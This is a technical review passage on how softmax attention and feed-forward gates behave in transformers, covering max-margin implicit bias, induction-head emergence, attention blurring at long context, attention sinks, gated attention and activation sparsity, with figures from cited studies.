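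Convergence is slow here because plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length. In the two-token example, every step would then be equally long, z would grow in proportion to t, and the weight on the useless token would fall exponentially. The paper proves the same behaviour for a head trained on many sequences, from any starting direction, if the tokens are nearly at right angles and all tokens other than the best one are equally useless. The distance between the direction of the head's weights and the max-margin direction then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4). When the output vector v is also trained, the proof requires much smaller steps, so the weights grow only like ln t and the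 distance shrinks like 1/ln t.

Adam also rescales its steps. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a dataset of sentence pairs, normalised gradient descent trained about as fast as Adam, and plain gradient descent was much slower. Rescaling also affects how sharply attention selects a token. In the two-token example, Adam with the same decay of 0.01 and its usual ε of 10⁻⁸ would widen the gap to about 20, leaving the useless token with a weight of about one in a billion. (Random batches would make the gap smaller, because Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, including noise.) So the same task can produce a soft preference or a nearly perfect switch, depending on the optimiser and its settings. For a real model, I would trust the theory to predict only whether selection gets sharper or softer, not how sharp it becomes. A gap that gives a token nearly all the weight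 against one competitor can also leave it with much less against thousands.

Some evidence suggests that real training moves attention toward single tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset for 400 epochs. They tracked 1/Σₜ aₜ², where aₜ is the share of attention on patch t. This measure equals 1 when one patch has all the attention, and it equals the number of patches when all share it equally. Attention narrowed to fewer patches as the norm of the last layer's key-query weights grew. However, this is one correlation in one model, and 400 passes over a small set of labelled images is close to the setting where the theory ought to work best.

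### When values and embeddings learn too

The theory so far holds fixed what each token contributes and trains only where the head looks. In a real transformer both change together. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study the simplest case, a list of trainable value vectors averaged with softmax weights sⱼ from trainable scores. Write uⱼ for the usefulness of value j and ū for the weighted average of all of them. Under the logistic loss, uⱼ grows at a rate proportional to sⱼ, and the score of position j changes at a rate proportional to

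sⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

A position that starts with a slightly more useful value gains attention, which in turn makes its value improve faster. Varre and colleagues prove that the positions keep their initial order, the gaps in usefulness keep widening, and in the limit one position receives all the attention. They guarantee only slow convergence, because their bound on the other positions' share of attention falls like 1/ln t, where t is training time.

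This task doesn't require attention to pick one token, because equal attention to identical values would fit just as well. Training moves away from equal attention anyway. A sharp head in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that its task needed a switch. The same mechanism may help explain attention sinks. In small transformers that Varre and colleagues trained on a copying task, a sink formed with softmax attention but not with sigmoid or linear attention, which don't force the weights to sum to one.

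In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) extend the max-margin result to trained embeddings. Their model classifies a text as positive or negative. In the first gradient step, each token's embedding moves along the output vector v in proportion to how much more often the token occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. They then freeze the embeddings and train only the query vector p, which grows without bound. If the direction of p converges, the limit selects every token that marks a label and is the max-margin direction for that selection.

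The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one such token and that all the others are equally common under both labels. Even then, the head may also select some irrelevant tokens unless a further condition holds. The proof also assumes an enormous embedding. Even for two texts of two tokens each, the stated condition requires more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions, so the theorem can't directly describe any actual network. Still, Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a two-layer model on film and business reviews. The more strongly a word's frequency pointed to one label, the higher its attention score was. This graded ranking fits a soft preference at least as well as a switch.

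### When one token is not the best choice

All these results depend on the fact that attention outputs a weighted average, and a linear function of a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the item that scores highest under that function. This reasoning may not apply with a different loss or different layers after attention.

The clearest exception is a task where averaging tokens gives a lower loss than picking one. Suppose two tokens carry noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity, with independent noise of variance 1 and 4, and the loss is squared error. Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an error variance of 0.8, while putting all the weight on the less noisy token gives 1. The best gap between the two attention scores is ln 4, about 1.4, and a larger gap makes the prediction worse. Counting tasks such as MAJORITY also call for an average.

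Label noise can keep attention soft, but only when no other part of the network can express the uncertainty. Suppose the two tokens still have values +1 and −1, but the loss is logistic and the useful token agrees with the label only 60 per cent of the time. The best output is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which the head reaches with a weight of 0.70 on the useful token. If the token is right more than about 73 per cent of the time, the best output exceeds 1 and the head hardens. It can also harden if the values are free to shrink, since they can then express the uncertainty instead.

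A nonlinear layer after attention can also make several tokens necessary, for instance when the answer depends on a combination of them. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that the attention weights then split into two parts. One part grows without bound and acts as a mask that excludes some tokens, while the other stays finite and sets the proportions among the rest. They support this with simulations rather than a proof. If this holds in larger models, attention would switch between sets of tokens and vary smoothly within each set, so a head could look like a discrete switch or a smooth function depending on which tokens one examined.

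Attention weights can keep growing under squared error, even though it penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short, because a head that has to copy a single token exactly still gains from suppressing all the others. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, use a task in which the context is a row of random vectors, the last token correlates with one of them, and the target is a transformed copy of the vector that comes after that one. For a simplified attention model, they prove that if gradient descent drives the training loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, the weights grow logarithmically in a max-margin direction. This is the same ln t growth as in the two-token example. They do not prove that gradient descent does drive the loss to zero.

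### Long plateaus and sudden drops

In the two-token example the head improves from the first step. Larger models often show no progress for a long time and then learn to select within a short period. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain this with a task in which only the last of T random d-dimensional tokens matters, and the target is a fixed linear function of it. The model has to learn both the function and where to look. Two numbers describe its progress: w, how far it has learned the function, and Δ, the score gap between the relevant token and the rest. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

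dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δ)/(√d · T)

dΔ/dt ≈ w/(√d · T)

At first only w changes, and it changes slowly because the relevant token gets just 1/T of the attention. The gap Δ can't grow until w has, since attending to the relevant token doesn't lower the loss until the model can use it. Then growth in each speeds up growth in the other, and the loss drops sharply. The time to leave the plateau grows like √d · T · ln(√d · T), so doubling the context length slightly more than doubles that time. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, the plateau is about B times shorter.

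Standard two-layer transformers trained with Adam showed the same plateau and drop, with different exponents. Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, where the model reads a list of pairs and must then give the partner of one item. The time to learn this task grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. They suspect the exponent is so high because two attention layers have to become selective together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar exponent for a modified transformer on a minimal task, where the time until an induction head appears grows as the square of the context length.

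An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must mark each token with its predecessor. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the same window, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4, and the loss curve showed a bump.

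To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which lets a single layer form an induction head instead of the usual two. One-layer models then showed the same jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models eliminated much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. It also came from as few as 15 snapshots of training, so the jump may have been less abrupt, or less closely timed with the formation of induction heads, than it looks in the training curves.

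Later work found the same timing in controlled settings. In the small transformer of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as the induction heads formed. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output then lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, which suggests that the second-layer heads solve the task. Gonon and colleagues saw the loss plateau and then drop in models with 2 to 32 layers.

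### Sudden learning and discrete computation

A sudden drop in the loss doesn't show that the network has learned a switch. The drop reflects how the weights change during training, while a switch is a property of how the output changes with the input once the weights are fixed. Zucchet and colleagues point out that deep linear networks, which have no switches, can also learn abruptly.

The smallest such network computes w₁w₂x and has to learn the function x. If both weights start at the same small positive value and the loss is half the squared error on inputs of unit variance, the slope u = w₁w₂ follows

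du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The slope follows an S-shaped curve in time. Starting from u = 0.0001, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Starting from 0.00000001, it takes 8.1 units to reach 0.1, but the rise to 0.9 still takes 2.2. The network computes a straight line through the origin at every moment, so the function stays smooth even while the slope rises quickly. In the two-token example, by contrast, learning has no plateau or jump, but the resulting function is close to a switch.

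The sudden appearance of an induction head during training does not show whether the head computes a discrete switch or a smooth function. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads in their models also match tokens that are only similar, which suggests that they compare vectors by degree rather than test for equality. In the models of Gonon and colleagues, the heads put nearly all their attention on the right token, so they behave like switches on typical inputs, but those inputs contain one clear match. Measuring how steep the transition is would require moving the query gradually from one candidate to another and recording where the attention goes in between.

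## How sharp attention is in trained models, and how length blurs it

Softmax attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens in view. A head that puts most of its weight on one token in a short text may therefore spread it over thousands in a long one, even if the scores stay in the same range. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this eventually happens to every head with bounded scores as the text gets longer. How soon it happens depends mostly on the spread of the scores.

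### Why attention weights shrink

Suppose a head's scores always lie between m and M, however long the text is. A token's weight is exp(s/T) divided by a sum of n such terms. The numerator is at most exp(M/T), and each term in the sum is at least exp(m/T). With δ = M − m, this gives

p ≤ exp(δ/T) / n

Swapping the two limits gives p ≥ exp(−δ/T) / n. So if δ and T are fixed, every token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

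The scores do have fixed limits. The vocabulary is finite, so all embeddings lie in a closed, bounded region. A feed-forward layer is continuous, so it maps such a region to another one. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which stays within the same bounds as the vectors themselves, however many there are. At every layer, queries and keys therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, and so do their inner products, which are the scores.

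The proof covers heads that attend to the whole text at a temperature above zero. It doesn't cover ALiBi, a position scheme that subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the token's distance. With ALiBi, the spread of scores grows with the length of the text, and all the distant tokens together add only a fixed amount to the softmax sum. Such a head can stay sharp on long texts, but only when it attends to nearby tokens.

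Blurring eventually causes errors. Suppose a single head has to detect one copy of a symbol a among n − 1 copies of b. Once the weight on a is too small to register in the computer's number format, the head's output is the same as for a text made only of b's.

### Logit spreads in Gemma

Veličković and colleagues gave a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open models from Google, and recorded the logit spread of every head. The spread averaged 5.69 in the 2B model (range 2.28 to 14.78) and 5.82 in the 7B model (range 0.09 to 32.74).

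At T = 1, a head with spread δ can give one of n tokens at most

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−δ))

which it reaches when all the other tokens share the lowest score. The table gives this maximum for the narrowest, average and widest spread in Gemma 2B. The last column shows the top token's weight if the other scores fill the range evenly instead.

| Spread δ | Maximum, 16 tokens | Maximum, 4,000 tokens | Maximum, 1,000,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens, scores evenly spread |
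|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
| 5.69 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 14.78 | 0.99999 | 0.998 | 0.72 | 0.004 |

Some heads can therefore act as switches on long text, but the average head can't. To give one of 4,000 tokens half the weight, a head needs a spread of at least ln 3,999, about 8.3. The spreads in Gemma 2B have a standard deviation of 2.05, so at most 38 per cent of its heads can reach 8.3, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the real share is probably much smaller. Even a wide spread doesn't guarantee that one token gets half the weight, as the last column shows, because that depends on how far the top token's score is above the bulk of the others.

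These spreads come from one file, and the same heads might show larger spreads on a different text. No one appears to have published the same measurement for the large models of 2026.

Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of longer and longer lists, and found that the attention entropy of the heads in its first block rose with the length of the list. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and ln n when n tokens share it equally. This is weaker evidence of blurring than the spreads, because entropy also rises with length in a head that always divides its attention equally.

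### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues tested how blurring affects accuracy by training a small network with a single attention head to name the class of the highest-valued item in a set. Each item had a random value between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent at 16 items, 89.7 per cent at 128, 53.8 per cent at 1,024 and 12.4 per cent at 16,384, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The attention maps were sharp at 16 items and became more uniform as the sets grew.

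Small errors in the scores also lower accuracy on long inputs. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, retrained this kind of network and then set its temperature to zero, so that the highest-scoring item got all the attention. Accuracy at 4,096 items was still only 36.3 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for the original network with soft attention. The cause was a fixed offset in the scores that differed by class and was worth between 0.002 and 0.006 on the scale of the values. Among 16 random values the top two differ by about 0.06 on average, so the offsets rarely matter in training. Among 4,096 they differ by about 0.0002, so an item from a favored class often outscores the item with the largest value.

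A second network shows the effect of blurring alone. It compares values directly and counts, for each item, how many others outrank it. With a soft count, it was right on 42 per cent of sets of 4,096 items. With the same weights at zero temperature, it was right on at least 99.96 per cent at every size. In this case the network had learned a discrete rule, and the errors came from the soft count.

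### Why sharpness needs large weights

The size of a score can't exceed the length of the query times the length of the key. Let σ_Q and σ_K be the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Veličković and colleagues show that

δ ≤ 2 σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ max‖x‖

where y is the vector that the query comes from and the x's are those that the keys come from. Normalisation holds the lengths of x and y roughly fixed, so a wide spread requires large query and key matrices.

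The growth required is modest if the other tokens stay well below the top one. Keeping half the weight on one token takes a spread of 2.7 at 16 tokens and 8.3 at 4,000, so the two matrices would each have to grow by a factor of about 1.75. Veličković and colleagues suggest that label noise may keep spreads small in practice. The fading gradient in the two-token example may also keep them small, because once attention is sharp on the short texts used in training, further training does little to widen the spread to what long texts need.

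### Restoring sharpness

One remedy is to lower the temperature T on long inputs. The adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues does this for any head whose attention has high entropy. In the trained max-finding network, it raised accuracy only from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent at 16,384. It helped Gemma 2B more, improving accuracy on nearly all of thirty textbook algorithms, but that model was also fine-tuned with the adaptive temperature and could adjust to it.

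*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is learned. A token whose original score is g higher than a competitor's then gets n^(sg) times the competitor's weight. If sg is greater than 1, even n such competitors together can't outweigh it. This works only if g doesn't shrink as the text grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right scaling depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score, which is why earlier analyses arrived at laws ranging from √(ln n) to (ln n)². In the max-finding task, the values fill their range evenly, so the largest value's lead shrinks like 1/n. If scores are proportional to values, no power of ln n is enough to offset this.

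A different remedy replaces softmax with a function that can give a token exactly zero weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use α-entmax, which sets

pⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

and chooses the threshold τ so that the weights sum to one. With α = 1.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. If 4,000 tokens have a score of 0 instead of one, these weights don't change, while the softmax weight of the top token falls from 0.67 to 0.002. The function is still continuous, so a token's weight reaches zero gradually as its score drops, without a jump.

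The full method, ASEntmax, also learns for each head how the scores should scale with length. In a recall task, small models trained on 64 tokens had to look up the values that belong to given keys. At about 65,000 tokens, ASEntmax was right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent for Scalable-Softmax, 9.3 per cent for plain entmax and 3.0 per cent for softmax. But at 4,096 tokens, ordinary softmax scored 97.8 per cent. It handled longer inputs far better in this task than in the max-finding task, probably because an exact match still scores well above the other keys as their number grows.

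Sparse attention doesn't help on every task. On copying at 64 times the training length, softmax and ASEntmax were nearly equal (85.5 and 86.6 per cent), Scalable-Softmax was better (95.8 per cent), and plain entmax failed completely. On this task, the ASEntmax heads had learned to soften their attention as length increased. On sorting, every method failed at eight times the training length. On max-finding, ASEntmax stayed above 60 per cent at 4,096 items.

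Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a passkey hidden in longer texts. At 16,000 tokens, the ASEntmax model retrieved it 97.4 per cent of the time and the softmax model 0.8 per cent. On a harder version at 8,000 tokens, the figures were 25.4 and 0 per cent. These models are small and were trained briefly, so softmax's failure here doesn't carry over to large models trained on long texts.

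*Faster Than Flash* (2026) presents a method that speeds up text generation by skipping low-scoring parts of the context. It reports an average sparsity of 82 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on long documents, with no loss of accuracy. The remaining 18 per cent can still be hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the result is better evidence that the model selects a subset of tokens than that it picks a single one.

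### Heads that do nothing

A head with nothing to contribute can attend to a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. This turns the head into a gate. Suppose the sink has score s₀ and a value of exactly zero. At T = 1 the head's output is then the output of ordinary attention over the other tokens, multiplied by 1 − p₀, where

p₀ = sigmoid(s₀ − L), with L = ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) over the other tokens

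The gate moves from nearly open (p₀ = 0.1) to nearly closed (p₀ = 0.9) as s₀ − L rises by 4.4, so it acts as a switch only in heads whose scores vary by much more than that. Lengthening the context from 100 to 10,000 tokens with similar scores raises L by 4.6, which is enough to reopen a closed gate unless the sink's score, s₀, rises too.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the sink in Wikipedia text. Switching on and off with the kind of input is a form of routing. A small model trained to copy the preceding token after certain trigger words also attended to the preceding token at the triggers and to the sink elsewhere.

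*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model that solves a similar task must form a sink, and that a model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve it without a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains why the sink's value vector is small. If a head puts all its weight on the sink, its output equals the sink's value, so an output of zero requires a value of zero. A head could also output zero by averaging many values that cancel, but the models formed a sink in the training runs tested.

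*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong sinks from Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This fits the idea that these heads are idle, but MMLU contains little code, so a head like the one in Llama 2-7B would look useless on it and still matter for programming. A sink is also only one sign of an idle head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) finds that several measures of inactivity pick out different sets of heads.

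### What an explicit gate changes

If attention sinks exist because heads need an off switch, a model with a built-in switch shouldn't develop them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by a sigmoid gate that depends on the current token. They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. With the gate, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent.

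The 46.7 per cent figure also implies that many heads in the ungated model have wider spreads than Gemma 2B's average of 5.69, unless the test texts were much shorter than the 4,096 tokens these models trained on. In a text of that length, a head with a spread of 5.69 could put at most about 20 per cent of its attention on the first token, averaged over all positions.

The gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116. To test whether this mattered, Qiu and colleagues compared the perplexity of several variants. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

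| Variant | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One gate per output number | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that can't close below 0.5 leaves the attention sink in place and loses about half of the improvement in perplexity. A single gate per head gives almost 90 per cent of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from being able to turn down a whole head in response to the input. Not all of it does, because normalising each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the added nonlinearity. The gate values also form a single cluster near zero with a tail, which is less like a switch than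 two clusters would be.

Gating also helped on long texts, but only beyond the training length. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long contexts, gated and ungated models trained to handle 32,000 tokens scored almost the same at that length (79.8 and 79.5). When both were extended to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension. The gated model may do better because its gate is computed from the current token and doesn't have to outscore a growing number of other tokens.

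### A one-bit memory

Soft selection also fails outside long texts. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues tested transformers on the simplest possible memory task, remembering one bit. A string contains the instructions "write", "ignore" and "read", each followed by a bit, and the bit after "read" must repeat the one after the latest "write". For example, the answer after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" is 0. A single attention head that attends to the latest write in effect solves the task, provided an earlier layer marks which bits follow a write.

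The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". Transformers appeared to learn these strings without error, but they made scattered mistakes when the share of "ignore" instructions was raised to 98 per cent or lowered to 10 per cent. The mistakes varied between training runs and even between checkpoints of the same run. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a state from one token to the next, needed only a twentieth of the training data to make no mistakes in any of 100 runs.

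Blurring could explain the errors on sparse strings, where the relevant write can be many tokens back. The errors on dense strings need another explanation, because the latest write is usually close. Liu and colleagues point out that the head must give more weight to writes than to other instructions, and more weight to the latest write than to all earlier ones. In a simplified one-layer model, they prove that even hard attention can select the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

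Their experiments support this. Adding a penalty for diffuse attention during training cut the errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them, and some of the sharpened heads focused sharply on the wrong write instruction. Across 10,625 trained transformers, including the rare kinds of string in training was by far the most effective remedy, and 6 of 25 runs trained this way showed no errors. A transformer can therefore learn to act as a one-bit memory, but sharp attention alone doesn't ensure that it does.

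Later work has mostly tried architectures that make the task easier. *PaTH Attention* (2025) changes how attention encodes position and proves that two layers can then solve the flip-flop task almost perfectly up to any chosen length. As with the hand-built solution for MAJORITY, the proof doesn't show that training finds weights that do this. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) combines attention with a recurrent network like the LSTM, on a task that needs both memory and retrieval. When both parts were trained together from the start, the model learned to rely on shortcuts through attention that failed on longer inputs. Training the attention later prevented this, so the recurrent part tracked the state and attention did the retrieval.

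## Feed-forward neurons as gates

One neuron in a feed-forward layer can open without another having to close, because neuron activations, unlike softmax attention weights, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### An on/off pattern and a linear map

A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by a gate. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, write this as max(0, u) = step(u) · u, where step(u) is 1 for positive u and 0 otherwise. Put these zeros and ones for a whole layer on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), with zeros everywhere else, and the layer becomes

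FF(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As long as x moves without turning any neuron on or off, D stays fixed, and the layer computes the linear map W₂DW₁x plus the constant W₂Db₁ + b₂. This is the spline account's A[x]x + b[x], with each region's matrix written in terms of the weights.

A layer with two inputs, three neurons and one output shows how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

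| Input (x₁, x₂) | Diagonal of D | Map in that region | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.5) | 1, 0, 0 | x₁ | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 1, 1, 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

When each input is 0 or 1, this network computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Between the second and third rows, the third gate opens and the slope of the output flips from +1 to −1. The output doesn't jump, because the third neuron's value is zero where its gate opens, so both formulas give 1 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. A ReLU neuron's output is therefore continuous even though its slope switches abruptly.

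Opening one gate changes the matrix W₂DW₁ only by adding that neuron's contribution, one of 3,072 in GPT-2 Small. Many gates have to change together before the layer applies a substantially different matrix to an input. The number of regions is weak evidence of such large changes, because three neurons can divide the plane into seven regions, and thousands can produce so many that hardly any two tokens share one.

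### Graded gates

The GELU replaces the step with a gradual rise. It computes u · Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below u. The diagonal entries of D are then values of Φ(u), such as 0.02 at u = −2, 0.5 at u = 0 and 0.98 at u = 2. The formula for the layer still applies, but D now changes continuously with x, so no region has a fixed linear map.

Most recent language models use a different layer, SwiGLU. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, list Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among them. It has three weight matrices:

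FF(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ], with SiLU(v) = v · sigmoid(v)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each channel (the counterpart of a neuron) is the product of a gate value, SiLU(v), and an "up" value. The gate value can exceed 1. For large positive v it is close to v, so doubling both v and the up value roughly quadruples the channel's output. Even if a hard step replaced the sigmoid inside SiLU, the layer would compute a quadratic function of x for each fixed pattern of open gates, rather than a linear one. For negative v, SiLU returns small negative numbers, down to about −0.28, so a closed gate doesn't fully block the up value.

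*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, says that gated units in effect route information through different subspaces but don't enforce strict sparsity.

### Which gates training favours

Gates make learning hard to analyse because the weights determine the gates, and the gates determine which weights receive a gradient. Saxe and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing the gates in advance. In their gated deep linear networks, each training example specifies which parts of the network are on, and the network is otherwise linear. Each pathway then learns like the small network w₁w₂x discussed earlier, but only from the examples on which it is on.

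They apply this to a task with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, which makes M² possible routes. A network could give each route its own hidden pathway or send several routes through a shared one. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway, A the strength of its input and output weights, H the strength of its hidden weights, and e the part of the target it still has to learn. In suitable units of time,

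dA/dt = (√P / M²) A H e

dH/dt = (P / M²) A² e

With M = 10, sharing one pathway among all 100 routes multiplies the learning rate of the hidden weights by 100 and that of the outer weights by 10. In a network with both shared and separate pathways, the shared ones therefore learn the task first and leave little error for the others to reduce, which Saxe and colleagues call a race.

In experiments on image datasets, networks trained on about 40 per cent of the routes also handled the untrained ones almost perfectly, but only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the networks learned the training routes just as well but failed on the others, because each route kept its own random features.

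The theory assumes a squared-error loss and data whose correlations share a convenient structure. It also doesn't predict which gates a ReLU network would learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by looking for a gated linear network that matches a given ReLU network throughout training. Such a network always exists, since it can copy the ReLU network's gates, but it helps explain the ReLU network only if it needs few distinct pathways.

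Their simplest case adds a third coordinate to XOR. The first two coordinates are ±1, and the third is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a flat boundary separates the classes for any Δ above zero. A network could use one pathway per class or one per example. Each pathway's learning speed depends mainly on the correlation between its inputs and their targets. In a class pathway, the first two coordinates of the two examples cancel, which leaves a correlation of Δ/2. In a single-example pathway, nothing cancels, so the correlation is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two correlations are equal at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82.

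ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons adopted whichever scheme was faster to learn. For Δ between 0 and 0.82, they learned a bent boundary even though a flat one would have worked. Gradient descent can therefore produce more gating than a task needs, simply because the gated solution is faster to learn.

A larger task asked for the properties of an item in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The ReLU network learned one group of neurons that was always on and three groups that were each on in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to one context, whereas an engineer would probably build a module for each. Each group produced some wrong outputs, which the other groups cancelled. The pattern continued with four and five contexts, and each group was off in only one context.

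Most of this still held with a second hidden layer, but the first-layer neurons then stayed on for every input and did no gating. In these small tasks, training finds distinct on/off patterns, but they overlap heavily, and no group of neurons has a separate function.

### How many neurons fire

Very few neurons in a trained transformer are on at once, whereas the pattern from the five-context task would have most of them on most of the time. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained the language model T5-Base with ReLU and counted the neurons with nonzero output. Before training, about 50 per cent were nonzero, as expected from random weights. After training, the average was 2.7 per cent, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, and no layer exceeded 12 per cent. The difference from the five-context task may arise because language has far more features, most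 of which are absent from any given token.

In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron fired on at least some of about 410,000 tokens, and 93.5 per cent of the neurons fired on less than a tenth of the tokens. The low average therefore comes from neurons that fire rarely, not from dead ones.

Li and colleagues found that neurons can fire sparsely without each responding to a meaningful category of input. When they trained a vision transformer on images with completely random labels, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer fired. Firing was also sparse with random images. They suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show for a simplified model that the first gradient steps reduce activations.

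The finding also holds in recent models that use a form of ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) examines networks with squared ReLU, which, like ReLU, outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention with other kinds of layer, 92.7 per cent of feed-forward activations were zero. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training.

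SwiGLU and its relatives almost never output exact zeros, so researchers measure how many small values they can set to zero before the model gets worse. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports this measurement for several model families on nine tasks. The table gives the largest percentage of values that could be set to zero while keeping 99 per cent of the original accuracy, with each column tested separately.

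| Model | Channel outputs | Gate values | Up values | Layer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 42 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 43 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

The fraction of activations that can be removed from these models is much smaller than the fraction that are exactly zero in T5-Base or Nemotron-H. Larger models tend to tolerate more removal, as in T5, where larger models also fired more sparsely. If the gates were mostly shut, one could set most of them to zero without harming the model. Surprisingly, in four of the five models here, the gate tolerates less removal than the layer's input, which hasn't passed through any activation function.

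In *Prox*, Liu and colleagues kept only the 30 per cent of channels with the largest outputs for each token. Perplexity rose by less than 3 per cent in most of the models they tested. They also found that ranking channels by gate value alone often selects the wrong channels, because a channel with an open gate and a tiny up value contributes almost nothing. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) instead trains SwiGLU's gates to make this selection, since selecting by the full product would require computing it first and so would not save that work.

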